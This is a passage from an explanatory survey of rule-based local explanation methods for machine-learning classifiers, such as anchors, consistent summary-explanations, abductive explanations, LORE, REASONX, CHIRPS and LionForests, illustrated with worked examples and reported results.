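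Ideally they would minimise the share of covered rows with a different output from the case. But this problem is NP-hard even when the model is a single decision tree, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Koriche and colleagues therefore treat the rule as a complete classifier. Rows that it covers get the case's output, and all other rows get the opposite one. Disagreements can then occur both inside and outside the rule:

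errors = covered rows with a different output + uncovered rows with the case's output.

On the seven records, with class 2 as the case's output, "if c2 then class 2" makes one error inside (record 3) and one outside (record 5). "If a1 and c2 then class 2" makes none inside and two outside (records 5 and 6). The two rules tie when k is 2 or more, and the shorter one wins when k is 1. The same accuracy formula did so badly in Korfhage's comparison because LazyRule compared rules for different classes, but here all the candidates end in the same class.

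The search uses a constraint solver, a general program that finds the best values of variables under given restrictions. One yes-or-no variable per feature records whether the rule uses that feature, and one per sampled row records whether the rule and the model disagree on it. The solver looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements that uses at most k features. It tests every candidate on the same sampled rows, whereas the anchor search draws new copies for each candidate.

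Counting the errors outside the rule makes the rules more precise on new rows, even though precision concerns only the covered rows. Koriche and colleagues compared this full version with a simpler one that counts only the errors inside. With up to five conditions and 1,000 sampled rows, the full version had a lower precision error on 23 of 25 datasets. Without the outside errors, the solver isn't penalized for choosing a narrow rule that covers a handful of sampled rows and, by luck, has no exceptions among them. Counting the outside errors has the same effect as recall does in PIC's score.

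The method has only a weak guarantee. Let d be the number of yes-or-no features and k the number of conditions in the rule. With (2/ε²) × (k ln d + ln(2/δ)) sampled rows, the solver's rule has an overall error within ε of the best possible, with probability 1 − δ. For 60 features (the average in the tests), five conditions, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 rows, ε is 0.22. The guarantee also assumes that the solver finishes. On 16 of the 25 datasets, it typically reached its 60-second limit and returned the best rule found by then, while Anchors took less than a second.

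Koriche and colleagues also argue that the precision error, averaged over cases, is no larger than the overall error, though they warn that it can be larger for a single case. The claim seems to fail even for the average, because the proof treats all cases as if they shared one rule, although each case gets its own. Suppose a model outputs "default" for one row in ten, with no pattern a short rule can capture. For a case with that output, a rule with five evenly split conditions covers one row in 32. It disagrees with the model on only 12.5% of all rows, but 90% of the rows it covers have the other output. If every other case gets the rule with no conditions, which is wrong for 10% of rows, the average precision error is 18%, higher than either rule's overall error.

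On all 25 datasets tested, the constraint method's rules disagreed with the model less often than Anchors' rules did. However, Koriche and colleagues measured this on rows in which every yes-or-no feature was equally likely to be on or off. For example, the four measurements of an iris flower, cut into three intervals each, become 12 such features. About 98% of rows drawn this way describe impossible flowers, because they put at least one measurement in no interval or in more than one.

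### Can an anchor rule anything out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, raise a more basic objection, in work first posted in 2025. They ask what an applicant learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. Before the explanation, the applicant can imagine many models that would return this output for this case. The explanation is informative if it leaves fewer possible patterns of outputs on some sample of other rows. They prove three results about anchors for decision trees, assuming numeric features with a continuous distribution:

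- If the precision is below 1 and the tree can have any depth, an anchor is uninformative.
- If the applicant knows a limit on the tree's depth, an anchor is informative.
- If the precision is exactly 1, an anchor is informative whatever the depth.

The proof of the first result starts with an anchor that has precision 0.95 for the output "reject", and any 1,000 other applicants whom it covers. These applicants can be assigned any outputs, such as "accept" for all 1,000. A tree can then put a box around each of them and output "accept" inside the boxes. However many boxes there are, they can be small enough to hold, in total, less than 5% of the probability in the anchor's region. The tree outputs "reject" in the rest of the region, except in one more "accept" area that brings the exceptions to exactly 5%. The anchor is valid for this tree and has the stated precision, but it is wrong about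 all 1,000 applicants.

A limit on depth prevents this construction because a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, and a large enough sample uses all of them. An anchor with precision 1 allows no exceptions, but sampling can't establish that an anchor has precision 1, because the lower confidence limit stays below 1 however many copies keep the case's output. Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, since the first result also holds for any finite number of anchors that don't overlap.

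The theorem is correct, but its standard is very strict. The 1,000 applicants are fixed first, and a tree is then chosen to suit them. If the model and the anchor are fixed first instead, a new row that is drawn from the same distribution and meets the anchor's conditions will have the matching output with probability 0.95, by the definition of precision. An anchor can't guarantee the output for any particular person, but it does provide information about people in general. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework rules out models only when this can be done with certainty, and they leave probable conclusions to future work. They also accept that such explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

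The continuous distribution also matters, because a tree can't isolate a row in an arbitrarily small box when there are only a few categorical features, as in the seven-record table. If the model's output for the case is class 2 and "c2" has precision 3/4, exactly three of the four records with c2 have that output, which excludes most of the possible patterns.

The theorem matters more when the altered copies are unrealistic. An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is wrong about 5% of the copies that meet its rule. If realistic rows make up less than 5% of those copies, the anchor could be wrong about every real applicant without falling below the threshold. Checking the anchor against the model's outputs on real rows would show whether this has happened.

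### Anchors that contradict each other

Two anchors for different cases can both cover a third case and predict opposite outputs for it. This can happen even in the seven-record table. Record 3 has output class 1, and one of its widest anchors at τ = 0.95 is "if b3 and c2 then class 1". The unlabelled case also has b3 and c2, but its own anchor is "if a1 and c2 then class 2".

Ribeiro and colleagues foresaw such conflicts but thought them unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision. They also describe a way to pick a small set of anchors that together cover as many rows as possible, which favours anchors with little overlap. If a conflict arose, they would alert the user and perhaps raise the threshold.

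In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) looked for conflicts between anchors on the three datasets from the 2018 paper: adult (earnings), rcdv (re-arrest after prison) and lending. They trained four kinds of model on each dataset and generated anchors for the whole validation set. They then used a logic solver to check, for every pair of anchors with different outputs, whether one row could meet both sets of conditions. They found conflicts in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the share of pairs with different outputs that conflict.

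| Model | adult | rcdv | lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 4.03% | 0.31% | 2.47% |
| Random forest | 3.27% | 0.25% | 1.18% |
| Logistic regression | 7.86% | 7.81% | 9.38% |
| Neural network | 3.61% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

For boosted trees on adult, 565 anchors produced 3,195 conflicting pairs, so conflicts are not rare. These figures count pairs of rules, not people. The solver looks for any combination of values that meets both rules, and it uses only simple facts, such as that a length of 17 is not above 30, so some conflicts may involve only combinations that never occur. In the seven-record example, no record meets both anchors.

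The definition also limits how many rows a conflict can affect. The model gives each row one output, so every row covered by both anchors is an exception to one of them. With τ = 0.95, the overlap is at most 5% of the sum of the two coverages, so two anchors that each cover 10% of rows can share at most 1% of all rows. This limit holds only if both precisions are measured on the same distribution of rows. It doesn't apply to overwriting, which tests each anchor on its own set of artificial rows.

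Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have a lower share of conflicting pairs, and suggest that anchor quality depends on model quality. Their lending results don't fit this well, because logistic regression had the second-highest test accuracy of the four models, at 83.5%, but by far the highest share of conflicting pairs. Coverage may be a better explanation, since rules that cover more cases are more likely to overlap. In Ribeiro and colleagues' tests, anchors for logistic regression had wider coverage than those for boosted trees or a neural network on all three datasets.

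A conflict between anchors doesn't make the explanation wrong for the person whose case it explains, because a case's own anchor always gives the model's actual output for that case. Conflicts become a problem when people apply anchors to other cases, which the clear conditions make tempting. Raising the threshold leaves less room for conflicts but also makes the anchors narrower, and no threshold below 1 rules out conflicts entirely.

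## Rules that allow no exceptions

Sampling can't show that an anchor has no exceptions, but exceptions in a fixed table are easy to count. Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, look for rules that no stored row contradicts. They want to prevent cases where a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their credit history was under ten years, and the applicant then meets somebody with an equally short history who got the loan.

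In "Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models", Rudin and Shaposhnik set three requirements for a rule. It must cover the case being explained and end in the class that the model returned. The model must have given that same class to every stored row the rule covers. The rule must also be simple enough to read. One of their examples is that all 500 people with a credit history of under five years were predicted to default. They call such a statement a "summary-explanation" because it only summarises the model's outputs.

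Unlike an anchor search, this method needs only a table of the model's past outputs. It doesn't have to generate new rows, so it works even when nobody outside the bank can run the model. The term "globally consistent" refers only to consistency across the stored rows, not across all possible applicants.

### Excluding the other class

A condition on one of the case's values excludes every record with a different value. A rule has no exceptions if its conditions together exclude every record of the other class. In the seven-record table, with the labels taken as a model's outputs, the case's four conditions exclude these records:

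| Condition | Class 1 records excluded | Class 2 records excluded |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 3 | 5, 6 |
| b3 | 1, 2 | 4, 6, 7 |
| c2 | 1, 2 | 5 |
| d1 | 2 | 5, 7 |

If the model puts the case in class 2, the rule must exclude records 1, 2 and 3. Only a1 excludes record 3, so the rule must contain a1. Adding either b3 or c2 excludes the other two, which gives two shortest rules. "If a1 and c2, then class 2" covers records 4 and 7. "If a1 and b3, then class 2" has no exceptions only because it covers no records.

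Finding a shortest consistent rule is a set cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item. The items are the records of the other class, and each condition corresponds to the set of records it excludes. Rudin and Shaposhnik prove that any set cover problem can be rewritten as a search for a shortest consistent rule, so the search is NP-hard. In practice, a general-purpose optimisation program usually solves it quickly.

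To avoid rules like "a1 and b3", a second version of the method searches rules up to a maximum length for the consistent one with the most support. On the seven records, it returns "a1 and c2".

Suppose there is no model and the case's class is unknown. A rule for class 1 must exclude records 4 to 7. The condition b3 excludes all of them except record 5, which any of the other three conditions excludes. So "if b3 and c2, then class 1" is consistent too, and it covers record 3. The rule "a1 and b3" covers no records, so it is consistent for both classes. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine the class of an unlabelled case. Class 2 has more support, but only by two records to one.

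To find the shortest rule, the search can use the case's own numeric values as thresholds, without first cutting the features into intervals. This works because tightening a threshold adds no condition and can't introduce an exception. A second step then loosens the thresholds as far as possible without covering any exceptions. In one illustration, "x2 is at least 20 and x3 is at least 30" covers 100 records, and lowering the thresholds to 15 and 22 increases that to 150.

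### Rules for credit applicants

Rudin and Shaposhnik tested the method on 9,871 applications for home-equity credit, which the credit-scoring company FICO had released for a competition. They trained eight kinds of classifier and produced 394,940 rules. When they did not divide the numeric features into ranges, the rules had 2.14 conditions and covered 1,020 applicants on average, and each took less than 30 seconds to find. Coverage varied widely, with one rule in ten covering 29 applicants or fewer and one in twenty covering 13 or fewer.

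The classifiers were right for only about 72% of the test applicants. A statement that the model predicted default for all 1,020 people like the applicant can therefore be true even if many of them repaid.

An entry based on these algorithms won a recognition award in FICO's competition. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes the entry's display, which showed the rule, the factors that contributed most to the prediction, and similar past cases.

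### Accepting some exceptions to gain support

Exceptions get harder to avoid as a table grows, because a rule must exclude every added record of the other class. Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining with Greater Support*, measured this on the FICO data with rules of up to four conditions. The best consistent rule typically covered 30 records in a table of 1,000, but only 22 in a table of 10,000.

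These figures are far below Rudin and Shaposhnik's, probably in part because the labels differ. *An Improved Summary–Explanation Method for Promoting Trust Through Greater Support* (2025), which develops the same approach, describes the label as whether the person actually repaid. Real outcomes produce more exceptions than a model's predictions because people with similar finances may repay differently, while a model tends to give them the same prediction. Peng and colleagues also used a geometric mean, which is less sensitive to a few very large values.

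Their remedy is a minimum precision q, which works like the anchor threshold but on a fixed table. The search returns the rule with the most support among those with a precision of at least q.

Peng and colleagues then checked rules found on 1,000 records against the full dataset of about 10,000.

| Requirement | Support in the 1,000 | Precision in the 1,000 | Support in the full data | Precision in the full data |
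|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 30 | 100% | 322 | 79% |
| Precision of at least 85% | 156 | 85% | 1,543 | 78% |

The strict rules, which allowed no exceptions in the smaller table, lost 21 percentage points of precision in the larger one, while the relaxed rules lost seven. The winner's curse again explains the drop. The strict rules ended up one point more precise than the relaxed rules in the larger table, but they covered about a fifth as many people.

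Relaxed rules take much longer to find than strict ones, because the program has to choose which exceptions to accept. On 1,000 records, the exact search took about 40 minutes per relaxed rule and less than two minutes per strict rule. On 4,000 records, the search for a relaxed rule didn't finish within two hours. Peng and colleagues therefore solve 40 small problems instead, each with 100 records and a quarter of the available conditions. They favour conditions that are more common in the case's class and keep the best rule they find.

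This takes about four seconds regardless of the table's size, but it can miss its precision target. On 10,000 records, its rules covered 962 people with a precision of 77%, below the target of q = 0.85. In an example from the 2025 paper, support rises from 88 to 2,114 at a precision of 82%.

### Looking for exceptions outside the table

Suppose a bank's model refuses Alice, who has ten open accounts. If the bank's table contains only a few customers with ten accounts and the model refused all of them, the rule "if ten open accounts, then refuse" is consistent with the table. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (Geng, Schleich and Suciu, 2022) uses this example to argue that a rule should also hold for customers who aren't in the table. Trying every combination of the other features would take far too long, so the paper's method searches for counterfactuals, which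 are altered versions of the case that receive the other output.

A rule without exceptions can't cover a counterfactual. For every counterfactual, it must therefore contain at least one condition that the counterfactual breaks. This is set cover again, with counterfactuals in place of stored records. The search works as follows:

1. Start with a candidate rule.
2. Ask a counterfactual program for rows that meet the rule but get the other output.
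3. If the program finds none, return the rule.
4. Otherwise, add a minimal set of conditions that excludes all the rows found, and go back to step 2.

An applicant aged 50, with four accounts, an income of 500 and a debt of 10,000, is refused. The candidate rule is "if age is at most 50 and there are at least four accounts, then refuse". The program finds two altered versions of the applicant that meet both conditions but would be approved. One has five accounts and an income of 900, and the other has an income of 600 and a debt of 2,000. Adding "income is at most 500" to the rule excludes both. Adding "at most four accounts" and "debt is at least 10,000" would also exclude both, but the rule would be one condition longer. If the program finds no more exceptions, it gives the applicant the rule with the income condition.

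Geng and colleagues explained 10,000 predictions of a decision tree trained on the Adult dataset, then used a program called GeCo to look for exceptions to the rules. They found exceptions to 97.4% of the set-cover rules and 87.0% of the anchors, but to none of the rules from their own greedy search. Each exception disproves a rule, because it is an actual input for which the tree returns the other output. Finding no exception is weaker evidence, since GeCo could have missed one, and the greedy search had already used GeCo to build its rules. With a neural network trained on Yelp reviews, 23% of the greedy search's rules still had exceptions.

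Another test used artificial classifiers that each consisted of a single rule, so the right answer was known. When the rule had six conditions, the greedy search recovered it exactly every time, while only 7.8% of the anchors and 1.3% of the set-cover rules had no exceptions.

An anchor with a precision of 0.96 can meet its own precision target and still fail this standard, which allows no exceptions. The search also covers combinations of values that may never occur in a real person. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to determine which combinations are realistic.

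### Irreducible rules and shortest rules

A consistent rule is irreducible if dropping any of its conditions would allow an exception. A shortest rule is always irreducible, but an irreducible rule isn't always the shortest. *Precise and Efficient Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Lefebre-Lobaina, Martinez and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with nine records and five features, A to E. One record of the other class differs from the case only in A and another only in C, so every consistent rule needs conditions on both. A condition on D excludes the three other records that remain, which gives a rule of length 3. Conditions on B and E also exclude them, but only together. The rule with conditions on A, B, C and E is therefore irreducible, even though it has length 4.

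A simple procedure finds an irreducible rule. It starts with all of the case's conditions, tries dropping each in turn, and puts it back if an exception appears. In *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024), the time this takes grows with the number of records times the square of the number of features. In *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025) make it grow with the number of features instead of the square. For each record of the other class, they keep a count of the remaining conditions that exclude it. A condition can be dropped unless doing so would bring a count to zero.

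For class 2 in the seven-record table, the counters start at 2 for record 1, 3 for record 2 and 1 for record 3.

- Dropping a1 would bring record 3 to zero, so a1 stays.
- Dropping b3 leaves record 1 at 1 and record 2 at 2, so b3 goes.
- Dropping c2 would bring record 1 to zero, so c2 stays.
- Dropping d1 leaves record 2 at 1, so d1 goes.

The result is "a1 and c2". If the method had tried c2 before b3, it would have dropped c2 and returned "a1 and b3", the rule that covers nothing. The order in which the method tries the features decides which of the possible rules the applicant sees. Marques-Silva and colleagues show that 20 features and only ten records of the other class can produce 1,024 irreducible rules.

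Finding the shortest rule is NP-hard, as the set cover argument shows. CovAXp, the method of Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues, searches for a short irreducible rule, though not necessarily the shortest. It first tries the features that exclude the most records of the other class, with a small bonus for features whose value the case shares with many records of its own class. It skips any feature that would make an earlier choice redundant, and backtracks when it cannot continue. In the nine-record example, it starts with E and produces the four-condition rule.

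The comparison covered five methods on random forests trained on 35 datasets, with ten cases from each dataset. The averages below cover the 322 cases for which every method finished. Recall and precision are computed from the forest's outputs on up to 10,000 training rows.

| Method | Conditions | Seconds | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest consistent rule | 2.36 | 1.36 | 10% | 100% |
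| CovAXp | 2.48 | 0.11 | 13% | 100% |
| Dropping conditions in turn | 3.44 | 0.15 | 5% | 100% |
| Greedy search with counterfactuals from the table | 4.54 | 19.6 | 8% | 100% |
| Anchors | 4.16 | 62.0 | 26% | 97% |

CovAXp's rules were about 5% longer than the shortest possible. Lefebre-Lobaina and colleagues report 10%, but that matches the share of cases in which CovAXp's rule was longer at all (36 of 350). The time saved matters most for difficult cases. The slowest search for a shortest rule took 216 seconds, while CovAXp never took more than 1.07 seconds.

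Anchors had exceptions in the table in 256 cases, but their average precision was 97%, and they covered at least twice as much of the class as any of the exception-free rules.

CovAXp can also allow exceptions. The user sets the share of the other class's records that the rule must exclude, such as 96%. This differs from setting a minimum precision, and a high share can be misleading when the rule's class is rare. If 900 of 1,000 records belong to the other class, a rule that excludes 96% of them still covers 36. If it also covers 12 records of its own class, its precision is only 25% (12 of 48).

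### From stored records to every possible input

One new record can break a consistent rule. Mencía, Béjar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model-Agnostic Explanations by Consensus* that a rule is safe from this only if the table already contains every row the rule could cover. Their proof assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same row.

In the seven-record table, "if a1, b2 and c2, then class 2" meets this standard. It leaves only f4 open, and records 4 and 7 have its two values between them. But the rule doesn't cover the case, which has b3. Even if the case and its output were added to the table, its only safe rule would be the one with all four conditions. Larger tables rarely help. With 20 yes-or-no features, a rule of length 2 covers 262,144 possible rows, and the table would have to contain all of them.

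Guaranteeing a shorter rule requires looking inside the model. For example, the invented model that uses only f4 puts the case in class 1 because it has d1. Among its outputs for the seven records, "if b3 and c2, then class 1" has no exceptions and is irreducible, because b3 excludes records 2 and 7 and c2 excludes record 5. But the model ignores both features, and anyone who can see how it works can check that it would put a row with b3, c2 and d2 in class 2. The rule that holds for every possible row is "if d1, then class 1".

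An abductive explanation, or prime implicant explanation, is a rule whose conditions guarantee that every possible input meeting them gets the same output as the case being explained. No condition can be removed without losing that guarantee. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, compute these explanations by translating the model into logical constraints. The usual search tries dropping each condition in turn, and a solver either finds an input that meets the remaining conditions but gets a different output, or proves that none exists.

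Checking that a rule has no exceptions among all possible inputs is much harder than checking it against a table. A single exception disproves a rule, but no known method can quickly confirm, for every kind of model, that a rule has no exceptions. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) states that the check is co-NP-complete over all inputs, but over a sample it takes time proportional to the sample's size. Some models are easier to handle, and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) lists fast methods for finding one irreducible rule for decision trees, naive Bayes and linear classifiers.

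Boosted trees are harder, because hundreds of trees contribute to each output. *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* (Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2026) suggests replacing them with rule ensembles. In a rule ensemble, each rule that covers a row adds to or subtracts from the score of a class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. The paper's example classifies iris flowers using six rules and a set of starting scores. For a flower with petals 1.4 cm long and 0.2 cm wide, the totals are 0.071 for setosa, −0.502 for versicolor and −0.381 for virginica.

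Petal length alone does not guarantee the output "setosa" with the weights that Hu and colleagues print, although they write that it does. Two of the rules add a total of 0.659 to virginica when the petals are wider than 1.75 cm, which would raise its score to 0.277. The explanation therefore also needs a condition on petal width. No flower in the iris data has petals that short and that wide, so the one-condition rule has no exceptions there. Covering every possible input can thus add conditions to a rule that are needed only for combinations of values that don't occur in real flowers.

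They then compared rule ensembles with boosted trees on 21 tabular datasets and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. For the images, the averages include only explanations computed within two hours.

| Model | Accuracy on tables | Seconds per explanation, tables | Seconds per explanation, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 93.3% | 0.72 | 3,773 |
| Rule ensemble, full weights | 93.1% | 0.09 | 3,286 |
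| Rule ensemble, weights rounded to two decimals | 93.0% | 0.02 | 1,064 |
| Rule ensemble, weights rounded to one decimal | 92.3% | 0.01 | 24 |

Part of the gain on tables comes from the smaller size of the rule ensembles, which had 130 different rules on average, while the boosted trees had 401 different paths. The rest comes from giving the solver an easier problem. With full weights, it computes the largest lead that a rival class could have over the predicted one, whereas with rounded weights it only has to decide whether a rival could tie, which is a plain satisfiability (SAT) problem.

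On the images, rounding to one decimal lowered the rule ensembles' accuracy by two to five percentage points, while rounding to two decimals barely changed it. In both cases the proof applies to the rounded model, which may classify some inputs differently from the original. A bank that wants to give its applicants this guarantee would have to make its decisions with the rounded model.

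## Rules read off local trees, forests and mined associations

A complicated model can be explained with less computation by training a small decision tree to imitate it near the case and taking the rule from that tree. If the model is a random forest, the rule can come from the forest's own trees. Most of these methods lose the guarantee that the rule holds for every possible input.

### From a path to a short rule

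*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses as an example a small tree for loan applications with seven paths.

| Conditions along the path | Output |
|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, job is clerk, income ≤ 900 | deny |
| age ≤ 25, job is clerk, income > 900 | grant |
| age ≤ 25, other job, age ≤ 17 | deny |
| age ≤ 25, other job, age > 17 | grant |
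| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job is clerk | deny |
| age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, other job | grant |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | grant |

A 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 follows the first path, which gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny".

Paths can contain two kinds of redundancy. The first is testing the same feature twice. On the third path, "age ≤ 17" makes "age ≤ 25" unnecessary, and on the fourth, the two tests combine into the range 17 to 25. Simplifying these tests doesn't change which rows the rule covers.

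The second kind is harder to spot, and the clerk's rule contains an example. The tree also denies clerks over 25 with incomes up to 1,500, so it denies clerks of any age whose income is at most 900. Dropping the age condition leaves "if job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny", which covers more rows and still matches the tree on all of them. The job and income conditions have to stay, because the tree would grant the loan if this applicant had another job or an income of 1,000.

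If the tree is the bank's classifier, the shorter rule is better. But if the tree is a surrogate trained on rows similar to a 22-year-old's, it may have learned little about 60-year-old clerks. The age condition is then useful because it keeps the rule within the region where the tree was trained.

### LORE: growing a tree around the case

LORE, the method in the 2018 paper, needs a model that it can query freely and some information about the range or distribution of each feature. It doesn't need the training data. With the settings that Guidotti and colleagues used, it works as follows:

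1. Make 500 copies of the case and change them over ten generations. Each generation keeps the best-scoring rows, swaps values between some of them and replaces other values at random. A row scores one point if the model gives it the same output as the case and up to one more for being similar to the case. It loses a point if it is identical to the case.
2. Do this again, but award the first point for the opposite output.
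3. Train a decision tree on all 1,000 rows, with the model's outputs as labels.
4. Return the path that the case follows as the rule.
5. Among the paths that end in the opposite output, find those with the fewest conditions that the case fails. Return these as counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the output.

In the first run, a row that is very similar to the case scores about 1.9 if it has the same output and 0.9 if it doesn't, so the output matters more than similarity. The second run rewards rows with the opposite output instead. As a result, about half of the final rows lie on each side of the model's decision boundary, and many lie close to it. Purely random changes to a case far from the boundary might produce hardly any rows with the opposite output, leaving the tree little to learn from.

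In the loan example, four paths lead to "grant". The clerk fails one condition on two of them and two conditions on each of the others. LORE returns the two paths with one failed condition, which amount to earning more than 900 or having a different job. It ranks paths only by the number of failed conditions, so a path that required an income above 90,000 would rank as high as one that required an income above 900.

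LORE has no setting for rule length. The rule has as many conditions as its path through the tree. The 2018 version also works only for models with two possible outputs.

### When the surrogate and the model disagree

A surrogate fails most seriously when it puts the case being explained in a different class from the model. In Guidotti and colleagues' tests, this happened for 7.5% of the people in the German credit data and 5.8% of those in COMPAS, a dataset on the risk of reoffending. The 2018 version takes the rule's class from the tree, so these people would get an explanation for a decision that the model didn't make.

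Detecting that mismatch takes only one comparison. It is harder to notice when the tree agrees with the model on the case but not on nearby rows. The clerk might then return with an income of 950 and be refused again, because 900 is the tree's threshold and the model's may be higher.

A second run may give the same applicant a different rule, because it randomly generates different rows and decision trees can change a lot after small changes in their data.

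Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022), in *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, changed LORE to reduce these problems:

- The new version generates five sets of rows instead of one and trains a tree on each. It merges the five trees into one, removes splits that make no difference to the output, and reads the rule from the merged tree.
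- If the merged tree disagrees with the model about the case, the method starts again.
- Users can list features that must not change, or that may change in only one direction. The method drops counterfactual rules that break these restrictions.
- When it makes an altered copy of the case from a counterfactual rule, it checks that the model really gives the copy a different output.

The new version also handles more than two classes. An explanation takes about five minutes on average.

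The right restrictions on counterfactual rules depend on the reader. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, under one counterfactual rule, the predicted risk would be low if the defendant were white. A judge who wants to check the system should see this rule, but the defendant can't act on it.

Using five trees averages out only some of the randomness, because every run still generates new rows. Guidotti and colleagues also acknowledge that these rows may not preserve correlations between features. As with anchors, some rows may then be impossible, and the tree may waste splits on them.

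### Adding constraints with REASONX

REASONX starts from a trained decision tree. State and colleagues turn each path into linear inequalities and pass them to a constraint solver, together with any conditions the user adds.

Suppose the clerk wants to know how to get the loan. Four paths lead to "grant". If the clerk adds that the job can't change and that age can only increase, two paths remain. Up to the age of 25, the clerk needs an income above 900, and after that, an income above 1,500. If age must stay at 22, only "income > 900" is left. If the clerk then adds that income can't exceed 850, REASONX reports that there is no answer.

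The solver removes the first kind of redundancy, inequalities that follow from others, such as "age ≤ 25" when age is fixed at 22. But the rule for the original prediction is still the tree's path, so the clerk's unnecessary age condition would remain.

A condition can also combine several features. In an example from State and colleagues, water is liquid when the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. The user can leave some feature values unspecified. If the room is at −10 degrees and the heater's warming is left unspecified, the solver computes that the heater must add between 10 and 110 degrees for the water to be liquid.

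The user can set a minimum confidence, and REASONX then ignores every leaf below it. It returns no rule if the case's leaf is below the minimum or if the tree and the model disagree about the case. With a surrogate of depth 3 on the Adult data, it returned a rule for 81% of the people tested at a minimum of 0.8 and for 70% at 0.95. Returning no rule is better than silently explaining the wrong output, but it leaves some people without an explanation. They can ask again with a lower minimum.

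A local surrogate can agree closely with the model and still provide no rule for the opposite output. On a set of German credit data, local surrogates agreed with the model 95% of the time, yet REASONX found such a rule in only 65% of cases. State and colleagues think the generated rows sometimes lay too close to the case to cross the decision boundary. If all the rows have the same output, a tree that always gives that output agrees with the model perfectly but can't show what would change the decision.

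User constraints can also make a leaf's confidence misleading, because they may select an unusual part of the group the leaf covers. For rules about the opposite output, REASONX therefore re-estimates the confidence by drawing 10,000 new rows from the remaining region and classifying them with the model. It draws the rows evenly across the region, so the estimate may differ from the figure for real people.

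Users can limit rule length by limiting the depth of the tree, since a path in a tree of depth 3 has at most three conditions. A shallower tree usually matches the model less closely. On the Adult dataset, agreement with the model was 92.1% at depth 3 and 94.8% at depth 5.

### Finding the conditions that a forest's trees share

A random forest already contains a path for the case in each of its trees, so it doesn't need a surrogate. The difficulty is that there may be hundreds of paths. Suppose a forest has three trees, and all three vote to deny a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 and a debt of 6,000:

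- Tree 1: income ≤ 900 and age ≤ 30
- Tree 2: income ≤ 1,000 and job is clerk
- Tree 3: income ≤ 850 and debt > 5,000

Hatwell, Gaber and Azad (2020), in *CHIRPS*, look for conditions that many of the paths have in common. Their method needs access to the forest's trees and to the training records, and works like this:

1. Keep only the paths from trees that voted for the forest's output.
2. Group similar thresholds, so that the three limits on income count as one condition, such as "income ≤ 900".
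3. Find the conditions, and combinations of conditions, that occur in many paths.
4. Rank them, giving preference to those that are common and that separate the classes well.
5. Start with an empty rule and go down the ranking. Add each entry only if it raises the rule's score in most random resamples of the data, for example 95% of them.
6. Remove conditions that contribute little.

The score, a stricter version of the Laplace estimate, divides the number of covered records with the case's output by the number of covered records plus the number of classes. With two classes, a rule that matches the forest on 20 of 21 records scores 0.87, and one that covers a single record and matches on it scores 0.33. Precision would rank the second rule higher. Hatwell and colleagues call the score "stability", but it doesn't measure whether a second run would return the same rule.

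If the labels in the seven-record table were a forest's outputs, "if c2 then class 2" and "if a1 and c2 then class 2" would both score 0.5. Adding a1 doesn't raise the score, so CHIRPS would keep the shorter rule.

The last step shortens the rule in two ways. If a rule contains "not white", "not Asian or Pacific Islander", "not American Indian" and "not other", and the data have only one other racial category, CHIRPS replaces all four conditions with "black". It also reverses each condition in turn and drops those whose reversal barely lowers the rule's precision. One rule for a prediction of low income in the Adult data had four conditions: low capital gains, not being a husband, limited education and being male. Reversing "male" lowered precision by only 1.6 percentage points, so CHIRPS removed it. Reversing each of the other three lowered precision by 17 to 81 points.

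Rules can be any length, but the score discourages long ones that cover few records. Because the resampling is random, a borderline condition might appear in the rule on one run and not on another.

CHIRPS can also return a rule that explains very little. When a forest predicted that one person would reoffend, CHIRPS returned the rule "if not white, then reoffend". Hatwell and colleagues conclude that the forest made this prediction because the person was African American. But the forest gave the same output to only 50% of the records that the rule covered, so the condition doesn't determine the output. The finding is still troubling, because CHIRPS takes its conditions from paths that the forest used, so the forest did test this person's race. The explanation also showed that the vote was almost tied, with a margin of 2.7%.

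### A guaranteed rule from a majority of the trees

LionForests also reads the paths in a random forest, but it returns a rule that guarantees the forest's output. As Mylonas, Bassiliades and colleagues (2022) explain in *Local Multi-Label Explanations for Random Forest*, if more than half of the trees vote for a class, the other trees can't change the result. The method therefore combines the conditions on the paths of just over half of the trees, all of which voted for the forest's output.

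In the three-tree example, two votes are enough. Combining the first two paths gives "if income is at most 900, age is at most 30 and job is clerk, then deny". Any row that meets this rule follows the same paths in both trees, so it gets two votes for "deny" whatever the third tree predicts.

CHIRPS might stop at the rule "if income is at most 900, then deny", which is easier to read. But a 40-year-old engineer with an income of 890 and no debt meets that condition without following any of the three paths, so the forest might grant the loan.

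A LionForests rule gets longer as more paths are chosen, because it must include every feature that any of them tests. A forest with 500 trees needs 251 paths, which together may test most of the features. Each added path can also narrow the ranges, since the rule takes the strictest limits on each feature. The method tries to choose paths that test the same features, but users can't set a maximum rule length.

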